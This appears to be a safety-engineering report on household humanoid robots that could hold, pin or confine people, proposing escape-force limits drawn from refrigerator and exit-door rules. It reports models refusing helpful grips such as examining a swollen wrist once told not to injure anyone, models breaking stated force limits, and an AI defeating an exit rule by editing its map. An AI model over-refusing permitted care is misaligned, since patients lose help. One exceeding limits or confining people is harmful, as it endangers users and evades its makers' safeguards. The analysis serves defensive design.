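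In a second case study, the same models decided how hard a robot should grip. The harmful tasks were to bruise a wrist and to gradually suffocate someone by gripping their neck, and the helpful ones included feeling a swollen wrist for fractures. With the safeguard, harmful grips fell from 67 to 1.7 percent, but helpful grips also fell, from 91 to 45 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet no longer provided any helpful grips, while GPT-4.1 Mini still provided all of them.

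The second study counted any grip force above zero, so it shows whether a model would grip but not whether the force was suitable. A grip that keeps a wrist still for an examination might be as strong as one that restrains the person. No robot touched anyone in either study, and none of the tasks was to hold a person who wanted to get away. Xie and colleagues also used models from early 2025, so their rates probably don't apply to current models.

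### Catching and holding someone who resists

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI-driven robot can catch and hold a person who is trying to escape. Current robot tests give general-purpose models much easier tasks. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) had five such models control a two-armed robot to stack bowls, store something in a safe, sort objects and cap a pen, none of which involves holding something that is trying to get away.

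The models are improving quickly, and GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher on these tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol. But they are slow compared with a person, who can pull an arm away in less than a second. Leet and colleagues needed three to eight hours to evaluate each additional model with 20 trials of every task, or between one and six minutes per trial.

A faster controller could handle the quick reactions needed to keep the robot balanced and its fingers closed, so the AI model would only have to decide to hold on. The G1 that pulled on a rope with 168 N relied on a controller that balanced it against the load, but the rope did not twist, kick or let go as a person might.

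How much skill a robot needs to restrain someone depends on how the restraint starts. A robot that reacts in 0.2 seconds has to allow for 40 cm of movement when it seizes a wrist moving at 2 m/s. It only has to keep its fingers closed to hold on to a forearm it is already supporting. It can also confine someone by standing in a doorway or pushing their empty wheelchair into the hall, which takes no more skill than ordinary housework. A robot's clumsiness therefore mainly protects people who are beyond its reach and still able to leave.

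### Where the force limit is enforced

If an AI system tried to make a robot squeeze a wrist with more than the permitted 160 N, whether it succeeded would depend on where the maker had implemented the limit.

| Where the limit is | How it works | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| In the hardware | The motor or a slipping clutch cannot deliver more torque | Wear, or a change of parts |
| In a separate safety-rated circuit | Dedicated electronics monitor the robot and stop it or reduce its force | A fault in the circuit, or a wrong setting |
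| In the software that plans the motion | The program caps its own commands | A bug, an update or an intruder |
| In an instruction to the AI model | The model reads the limit and tries to respect it | The model misjudges the force or ignores the instruction |

A hardware limit is the hardest to change, but it caps torque, and the same torque produces more force closer to the joint. Ignoring the arm's own weight, an arm just strong enough to hold NEO's 8 kg payload 60 cm from the shoulder can press with more than 160 N on anything less than 29 cm from the shoulder. To keep the force below 160 N even at 10 cm, the maker would have to cap the torque at 16 newton-metres, and the outstretched arm could then lift only 2.7 kg. A household robot that can carry the shopping therefore probably needs sensors and electronics to enforce its contact limits.

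A separate safety circuit is well suited to enforcing a force limit because it only has to compare a measurement with a number. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) similarly points out that simple monitors can enforce rules such as halting when a person comes within half a metre, without any reasoning by a language model. If the AI system cannot change the circuit's settings, the limit still applies when the system makes a bad decision. The circuit must also be able to measure or reliably estimate the force wherever the robot might touch someone.

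If the software that plans the robot's motion also sets the force limit, one error can affect both the plan and the limit. The yielding arm in the *GentleHumanoid* experiments has this kind of limit, which DGUV's testers would ignore. 1X, Figure and Unitree list no maximum contact force, so a buyer cannot tell from their specifications where a limit would be enforced.

Telling the model to limit its force is the weakest option. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests that checks, among other things, whether models obey a particular robot's stated physical limits. According to *ARC* (2026), those limits include force, and every major model tested broke them at least 30 percent of the time. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, and later ones may do better. But if a care robot touched its owner 50 times a day and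 broke the force limit in 1 percent of contacts, it would press too hard once every two days on average.

Developers can combine several of these methods. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about safety before acting, while low-level systems handle tasks such as avoiding collisions. Leet and colleagues put software guards between the model and the robot. The guards can alter or reject an action before the robot moves. They cite earlier tests in which unsafe actions by GPT-6 Astra damaged the hardware and eventually halted the evaluation. The guards restrict the robot's movements, so they would not necessarily limit the force it applies to a person.

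Even a perfectly reliable force limit would permit many kinds of restraint, because a safety circuit can measure the force on someone's wrist but not whether they want to leave. The AI system has to judge that, and the tests give little reason to rely on its judgement.

### When people might want a robot to hold someone

A complete ban on holding people would avoid relying on the AI system's judgement, but a robot that could not close its hand around an arm would be much less useful for steadying patients who are about to fall, as nurses do. This kind of holding is the easiest to defend because the patient may have agreed to it in advance.

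Stopping someone with dementia from walking into traffic is harder to judge. Suppose a 70 kg man is walking towards the road at 1 m/s and a robot takes hold of his forearm. Stopping him in half a second, over 25 cm, takes an average force of 140 N, which is below the 160 N limit. The contact limits would therefore not prevent the rescue, though a 30 kg robot would have to lean or step back to avoid toppling.

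If the robot holds him just as firmly at his front door every afternoon, it confines him. Because the force is the same in both cases, the robot would have to judge how close the danger is, whether he understands it and whether speaking to him would be enough. It could easily misjudge a man who knows the road well and is going out to buy a newspaper. Being grabbed by a machine might also frighten him into struggling, and he could fall.

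People also disagree about whether a robot should use force to defend someone. In *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023) showed people animated videos of an attack and analysed 299 valid responses from Japan and 249 from the United States. In each video, a human, a humanoid robot or a self-driving car defended the victim. Participants rated how acceptable they found the defender's actions on a seven-point scale.

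The average rating fell below neutral only for the self-driving car in Japan. Participants in both countries were more willing to accept a humanoid that pushed or disarmed an armed attacker than one that used lethal force. Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a robot, while Americans showed no significant preference. These ratings suggest some support for robots that use moderate force, but each video lasted eight seconds and made it obvious who the attacker was.

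Cooney and colleagues point out that a real robot would have to distinguish a true attack from a joke or play-fighting, and that an attacker might pretend to stop. They imagine a future robot caretaker that holds a struggling attacker while the police take over by remote control. If such a robot held the victim by mistake, it would help the attacker. Cooney and colleagues doubt that most current robots have the necessary abilities, and consider force justifiable only if the robot can assess the situation accurately and is likely to do less harm by intervening than by doing nothing.

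A ban would remove the risk of such mistakes, but the robot would have to leave the victim to defend herself unless it could help without holding anyone, for example by sounding an alarm or standing in the attacker's way. A ban might also prevent contact that nobody meant to forbid. When Xie and colleagues told Claude 3.7 Sonnet not to injure anyone, it would no longer grip a swollen wrist even to check for a fracture.

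## Design rules that limit the force needed to escape

A rule that limits the force needed to escape would be less drastic than a ban on holding people. The robot could still hold a forearm or stand in a hallway, but the person could always get free by pushing, pulling or twisting with no more than a stated force. American law has had a similar rule for refrigerators since the 1950s.

### Refrigerators that open from the inside

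Older refrigerators latched when the door closed, and every year some children climbed in and suffocated. The U.S. *Refrigerator Safety Act* (1956) banned new household refrigerators from interstate commerce unless the door could open from the inside. Government engineers and the industry had already agreed on most of a technical standard, but not on how hard a trapped child would push.

The National Bureau of Standards' *Preliminary Report on a Study of Child Behavior* (October 1956) describes an experiment that tested whether children could get out of a refrigerator-sized space. Researchers built a ventilated plywood playhouse with the inside dimensions of a refrigerator and used a cartoon to lure 201 children into it, one at a time. The door then closed, leaving the child in the dark. An observer let out children who became upset, and no child cried for as long as three minutes. The table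 shows how many children of each age got out with four of the release devices.

| Age in months | Push of 80 N (18 lb) | Push of 53 N (12 lb) | Ring to press | Doorknob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 2 of 8 |
| 31–41 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 9 | 5 of 12 |
| 42–54 | 3 of 13 | 8 of 11 | 2 of 9 | 11 of 11 |
| 55–71 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 16 | 16 of 19 |
| All | 9 of 31 | 21 of 32 | 7 of 41 | 34 of 50 |

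Children also failed to escape for reasons other than lack of strength. Many knocked, slapped or kicked harder than necessary, but too briefly to release the latch. Some opened the 80 N door a fraction of an inch before it snapped shut. Others pulled the ring they had to press, or pushed on the hinge side or the wrong wall. In the youngest group, 13 of 35 children cried continuously and made no physical effort to get out. With the most successful device, a sideways push in any direction shifted a floor panel and opened the door, so the child did not have to find anything. Of the 16 children who tried it, 12 escaped.

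*Behavior of Young Children Under Conditions Simulating Entrapment in Refrigerators* (Bain, Faegre and Wyly, 1958) published the results of tests with children in October 1958, the month the US safety standard for refrigerator doors took effect. *Refrigerator Safety Act Regulations* (US Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2002) gives the standard's terms. A push of no more than 66.7 N (15 lb) anywhere along the inside of the latch edge must open the door. A maker can instead fit an inside knob that turns with no more than 0.57 newton-metres. The release has to work with the power on or off, after spills, and after the door has opened and closed 300,000 times. It must also free the door completely, so that the child needs little or no further effort to open it.

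The force limit is high for small children. The National Bureau of Standards also put 31 children in a version of the playhouse that recorded their pushes but did not open. By its figures, 17 of them never reached 66.7 N. The recordings were imprecise and included pushes on the walls, so more than 17 may have been unable to push the door that hard.

Deaths fell nevertheless. In *Effectiveness of Measures to Prevent Unintentional Deaths of Infants and Children* (1985), Kraus counted 84 children who died in refrigerators or freezers in California between 1960 and 1981. The death rate rose in 1966–68 and then declined significantly. Refrigerators from the 1950s lasted about 15 years, which may explain the delay. None of the incidents from 1972 on involved a refrigerator made under the new rule, although an informal survey found several such models at a Los Angeles County dump. Kraus could not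 rule out other causes, such as closer supervision or stricter enforcement of the state's law on abandoned refrigerators.

The rule may have worked better than its force limit suggests because 66.7 N is a maximum. CPSC gives a magnet as an example of a mechanism that meets the rule, and a magnetic catch may open with much less force. But the old latches stayed dangerous for decades, and eight children died in 1983, six of them in pairs. The rule also covers only household refrigerators, not separate freezers. Kraus found that 31 other children in California suffocated in washers, dryers, coolers and similar containers over the same 22 years. A rule written only for humanoids could likewise miss a motorised bed or an electronic lock.

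### Opening forces for exit doors

Building codes limit how hard people have to push to leave a room. The International Building Code, a model code used in the United States, sets a maximum of 22 N for ordinary hinged interior exit doors, according to *2021 IBC Opening Force and Operable Force* (2021). Fire doors and other types may take up to 133 N to start moving and 67 N to open fully. These limits apply to force at the latch side, where a person has the most leverage. A handle that turns may take up to 3.15 newton-metres to unlatch. New York City's code, in *Door opening force*, excludes the force needed to release the latch from the 22 N limit.

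The lowest of these limits suits weak people well. The weak woman in the strength table can push with 23 N and pull with 27 N when standing unbraced, and pull with 20 N when seated. In the playhouse, 30 of the 31 children with recorded pushes exceeded 22 N at some point. Even the strong man could not open a door that takes 133 N if he pushed with one hand and no brace, since he manages 132 N. The limit for handles is slightly too high for the weak woman, who can twist with 3.1 newton-metres, but the refrigerator knob takes less than a fifth of that.

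Reasonable starting limits for the force needed to escape a household robot would be 22 N for a push or pull and 0.57 N·m for a twist. These limits suit a release that works at once. A release that takes half a minute of steady effort has to require less force, because nobody can keep up their maximum for that long.

A release also has to work under load, because someone who panics will keep pulling against the robot's fingers while reaching for the control, and the pull may jam the mechanism. The European standard for panic bars on emergency exits addresses a similar problem by requiring the door to open with minimal effort even when 1,000 N presses on it, according to the lock company ASSA ABLOY's *Specification Manual*.

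### What robot rules say about getting free

The closest rule for robots is DGUV's requirement that a trapped worker always have a means of getting free. DGUV also calls for emergency stops within easy reach and simple procedures for retracting the robot. It tells employers to treat being clamped, or being unable to get free, as a separate hazard in workplace assessments. It recommends yearly inspections because joints and brakes wear. But it sets no maximum force or time for getting free, and does not explain how someone with both hands trapped should operate a switch. Its guidance covers factory robots and excludes household and service robots.

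ISO's draft report on machinery might extend to homes, since it lists consumers among the people it can affect, but it limits only the contact itself and leaves out later risks, such as a fall. David Brandt of Universal Robots notes that ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around. The unfinished ISO 25785-1 is also limited to industry, and he considers the rules for other settings even weaker. Of these rules, only the refrigerator rule clearly sets an escape force for a household product.

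### Joints that give way under a steady push

If a robot's arm and fingers move aside whenever someone pushes them with more than 22 N for half a second, a person can escape most holds that depend on motors, such as a powered grip on a wrist or an arm pressed across a lap. The playhouse results suggest that the joints should also respond to several short blows in a row, because frightened people may hit the robot instead of pushing steadily.

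The main drawback is reduced carrying capacity. A 2.2 kg bag pulls on the robot's hand with about 22 N, so a simple force threshold would make the robot drop it. The controller could weigh the bag at pickup and react only to later changes, but it might then treat a person's arm as part of the load.

Helping someone out of a chair is harder, because the person may lean on the robot with 200 N. The robot could keep its forearm firm and let the person hold it like a rail. Its fingers would stay open, so the person could let go at any time. This would not work for someone whose grip is too weak, and the robot cannot catch a falling person while its fingers are open.

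Joints designed to yield when pushed won't do so if their control software fails or if pushing on the arm can't turn their gears. They may also yield only until the arm hits a wall or furniture, leaving a gap too small to escape through. They don't help someone pinned under the robot's weight or confined behind a locked door.

### Brakes that a trapped person can release

A manual release frees a person held by braked arms or locked fingers, and it can work after the motors have lost power. For fingers, the simplest version might be a lever on the back of the robot's hand that disconnects them from their gears. An electrical switch is less reliable because spring-loaded brakes need current to stay open, and the battery may be flat.

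The release has to be within reach in every position in which the robot could trap someone. A woman held by the wrist at arm's length cannot reach a lever on the robot's back. If the robot holds both her wrists, she cannot use a lever on its hands either, unless she can press it with her chin, elbow or foot. A second release might respond to a spoken word, but it must still work if the robot's main computer develops a fault.

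A release lever can also be pulled at the wrong time. A toddler might pull it while the robot is carrying a pan of hot soup or steadying a grandfather on the stairs. A lever that frees only one hand would do less damage than one that releases the whole robot. If a braked robot is kneeling over someone, releasing all its joints at once would drop it on them, so the leg joints need a separate control or a mechanism that lowers the body slowly.

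### What a stop button does

A stop button can make it harder for a trapped person to escape, as a badly designed brake release can, or it can make it easier. The table compares four ways a humanoid can respond when someone presses stop.

| Response to the button | Robot holding a wrist | Robot kneeling over a person | Robot standing in a doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the power and locks the joints | Grip stays closed | Stays over the person or tips over | Stays there or topples |
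| Cuts the power and goes limp | Fingers loosen, unless their gears hold them | Drops onto the person | Collapses in the doorway |
| Keeps the power on and holds its position | Grip stays closed | Stays over the person | Stays there |
| Opens its hands, then moves away | Wrist comes free | Person comes free | Doorway clears |

The last response is best for getting free, but it could drop a person the robot was supporting. It also depends on power, sensors and balance, and a failure in any of these may be why someone pressed the button. A robot therefore also needs a mechanical hand release for when the controlled response fails.

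A single large button that makes the robot open its hands first would be easier to use than separate "stop" and "release" buttons, because people under stress are likely to press the wrong one, just as some children pulled the ring they should have pressed. A robot that is holding someone upright could first announce that it is about to let go and lower the person towards a chair, but it would have to finish within a few seconds to avoid prolonging the restraint.

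### A cap on total mass

Limiting a robot's mass is the most direct protection against pinning. The weak woman in the strength table can push upward with 103 N, enough to lift about 10.5 kg off herself or raise one end of a stiff 21 kg robot. All four humanoids compared earlier are heavier than 21 kg, including NEO at 30 kg. A light robot is also easier to drag out of a doorway and hits with less energy if it falls on someone.

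A 10 kg robot on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 starts to slide at a horizontal force of 49 N, so it could not pull anyone out of a chair. It could fold laundry and fetch a glass of water, but would have trouble with a full laundry basket.

The cap also fails if it excludes the robot's load, since a 10 kg robot that falls while carrying 10 kg of shopping may put the weight of 20 kg on someone. The cap doesn't protect the smallest children either, because a 10 kg robot has more than 80 percent of the mass of a 12 kg toddler. It also doesn't stop a robot from confining someone by locking a door.

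### A base that rolls when pushed

A robot on free-rolling wheels is easy to push out of a doorway. If rolling resistance is 1.5 percent of its weight, a 60 kg robot starts to move at about 9 N. A steady 22 N push moves it 80 cm in 2.7 seconds. The wheeled robot with locked wheels took 163 N to move and toppled instead of rolling.

But a robot that rolls away so easily can't steady a person who leans on it. It would also roll down a 1-in-12 ramp, where gravity pulls it downhill with about 49 N. It therefore needs brakes that hold on slopes and release when someone pushes. Those brakes can fail, and a flat battery would leave them locked unless they had a manual release.

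Even a low door sill could keep a person from rolling the robot away. If the wheels are 20 cm across and the leading pair carries half the robot's weight, pushing that pair over a 1 cm sill takes about 142 N at axle height, more than six times the proposed limit. The wheels also don't help if the robot has wedged its arms against the door frame, has fallen over, or has no room to roll.

A legged robot can imitate a rolling base by stepping away when someone pushes it, as one experimental humanoid does when someone pulls its wrist. This works only while its balance control is running. A robot on wheels or legs also has to move in the right direction, because in a narrow hallway it could retreat ahead of the person and keep blocking the way.

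### A rule against stopping in exits

A rule against stopping in doorways can keep a robot from blocking them. The robot would need a map of the exits and would have to check, before crossing one, that it could reach free space on the other side. The rule should also forbid the robot from moving toward a door in response to someone heading there. Otherwise, it could still guard the exit from a permitted distance. Unlike a base that rolls when pushed, such a rule helps people who cannot push at all.

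A rule that keeps the robot away from doors reduces the floor space it can use. If the robot has to stay out of a half-circle with a radius of one metre in front of each door, two doors take up about 3.1 m², which is 35 percent of the floor in a room three metres square. In a small flat, the robot might have nowhere to wait. The rule would also need an exception for holding a door open, and the robot could then block the doorway again.

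The rule is least dependable when the robot breaks down, as the robotaxis did in Wuhan, because a robot that has lost power cannot follow it. A small reserve battery could let the robot move clear after an ordinary power failure but not after a motor fault, so the robot should also be easy to push. A person or AI system trying to keep someone inside could also defeat the rule by marking the exit as ordinary floor on the map. The maker could prevent this by having a separate safety system check the map, though that system would need a reliable way to recognise doors.

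The same rule could cover locking doors and moving wheelchairs, walking frames and phones. A robot may have good reason to do any of these, as when the owner asks it to lock the house at night, so a workable version might let it lock only doors that everyone inside can open, and require it to leave mobility aids within their user's reach.

### A call for help that does not depend on the robot

An alarm shortens any hold if someone comes to help, though it does not release the person. It is the only one of these measures that helps both when a person's wheelchair has been taken away and when a robot has fallen on them. The alarm should have its own battery and connection, because a robot that has crashed or been taken over may not relay a call for help.

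A trapped person may be unable to press a button, or may not try, as in most of the long waits in the Cambridge study. Kraus prefers safety measures that work without anyone having to act, and an automatic alarm comes closer to that than a button does. For example, it could call for help if the robot has touched someone continuously for five minutes or stood in an exit for one minute.

Automatic alarms also go off by mistake. If a care robot touches its owner 50 times a day and one contact in a thousand triggers an unnecessary call to a neighbour, she gets a false alarm every 20 days on average. She might tolerate that, but at one contact in a hundred she would get a call every other day and might stop answering. Whoever comes needs to know how to move the robot, so its release controls should be visible and labelled on the outside.

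### Which measures work against which holds

The table assumes that each measure works as intended. "Partly" means that it helps some people or only in some positions.

| Hold or obstacle | Yielding joints | Hand release | Mass cap | Rolling base | Exit rule | Call for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered grip or arm | Yes | Yes, if it also disconnects the motor | No | No | No | Shortens it |
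| Locked grip or braked arm | No | Yes | No | No | No | Shortens it |
| Robot's weight on a person | No | No, and may make it worse | Yes, except for small children | No | No | Shortens it |
| Robot standing in a doorway | No | No | Partly | Yes, if the floor is flat | Yes | Shortens it |
| Robot lying in a doorway | No | No | Partly | No | No | Shortens it |
| Robot that moves to guard an exit | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Shortens it |
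| Locked door or removed wheelchair | No | No | No | No | Only if it covers these acts | Shortens it |

To cover every row, a maker would need at least a hand release, a mass cap, an exit rule that includes locks and mobility aids, and an alarm. The mass cap conflicts most with what buyers want from a humanoid, but if a maker leaves it out, some owners could not get out from under the robot without help.

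### Testing escape force with weak and strong users

A test could begin without volunteers, as the refrigerator test does. Testers let the robot close its hand on a padded artificial forearm fitted with force sensors. They then pull the forearm slowly lengthwise, pull it sideways and twist it, and record the lowest force or torque that frees it completely. They do this with the robot running normally, after someone has pressed stop, with the power cut, and with the robot braced against a door frame. They also operate the release while the forearm pulls on the robot's fingers with 200 N.

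In the doorway test, the testers push the robot at the heights a standing adult, a wheelchair user and a toddler would use, then check that the opening is wide enough. In the pinning test, they lay the robot across a mannequin and measure the force needed to lift or tip it off. The robot passes if no result exceeds 22 N or 0.57 newton-metres. For pinning, this limit is far stricter than the mass cap above, because 22 N can lift one end of a robot only if it weighs about 4.5 kg or less. A regulator might accept a higher limit for pinning, such as the weak woman's upward push of 103 N.

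Volunteers come next, because a force gauge cannot show whether people find the release. The testers first measure how hard each volunteer can pull in the position in question, then calculate

*R* = *F*<sub>escape</sub> / *F*<sub>person</sub>

If *R* is above 1, the person cannot pull free by steady force. For a wrist hold that opens at 60 N, the seated pulls in the strength table give an *R* of 3 for the weak woman, 0.56 for the average woman and 0.21 for the strong man. Keeping *R* at or below 0.5 would let most people keep trying for about a minute.

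The volunteers should include women over 75, wheelchair users and people with arthritis, and the testers should not explain the release beforehand. The testers should record who gets free, how long it takes and what each person tries first. If 59 randomly chosen people from a weak group all escape, the testers can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of that group would, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05. If even one person fails, they need to test more people. None of the release devices in the playhouse came close to this standard.

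The test should also include strong users, because their pull can expose faults that a weak person's pull might never reveal. A man who pulls with 281 N may topple the robot onto himself, wedge his hand more tightly into its fingers, or trigger a controller that increases force in response to resistance.

During an escape test, an observer needs an independent way to open the robot's hand at once, and volunteers should be free to stop at any time. Frail people can safely try to escape a light grip or get past a robot in a doorway, but testers should not lay a 30 kg robot on an 80-year-old's chest. Children could try to push past a robot in a doorway as part of a game, with a parent beside them. These precautions make the test calmer than a real emergency, so it will probably overstate how many people would escape.

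The refrigerator standard requires the release to still work after 300,000 door cycles, because latches wear. A software update can change a robot's grip or balance, so the maker would have to repeat the powered tests after every update that affects either.
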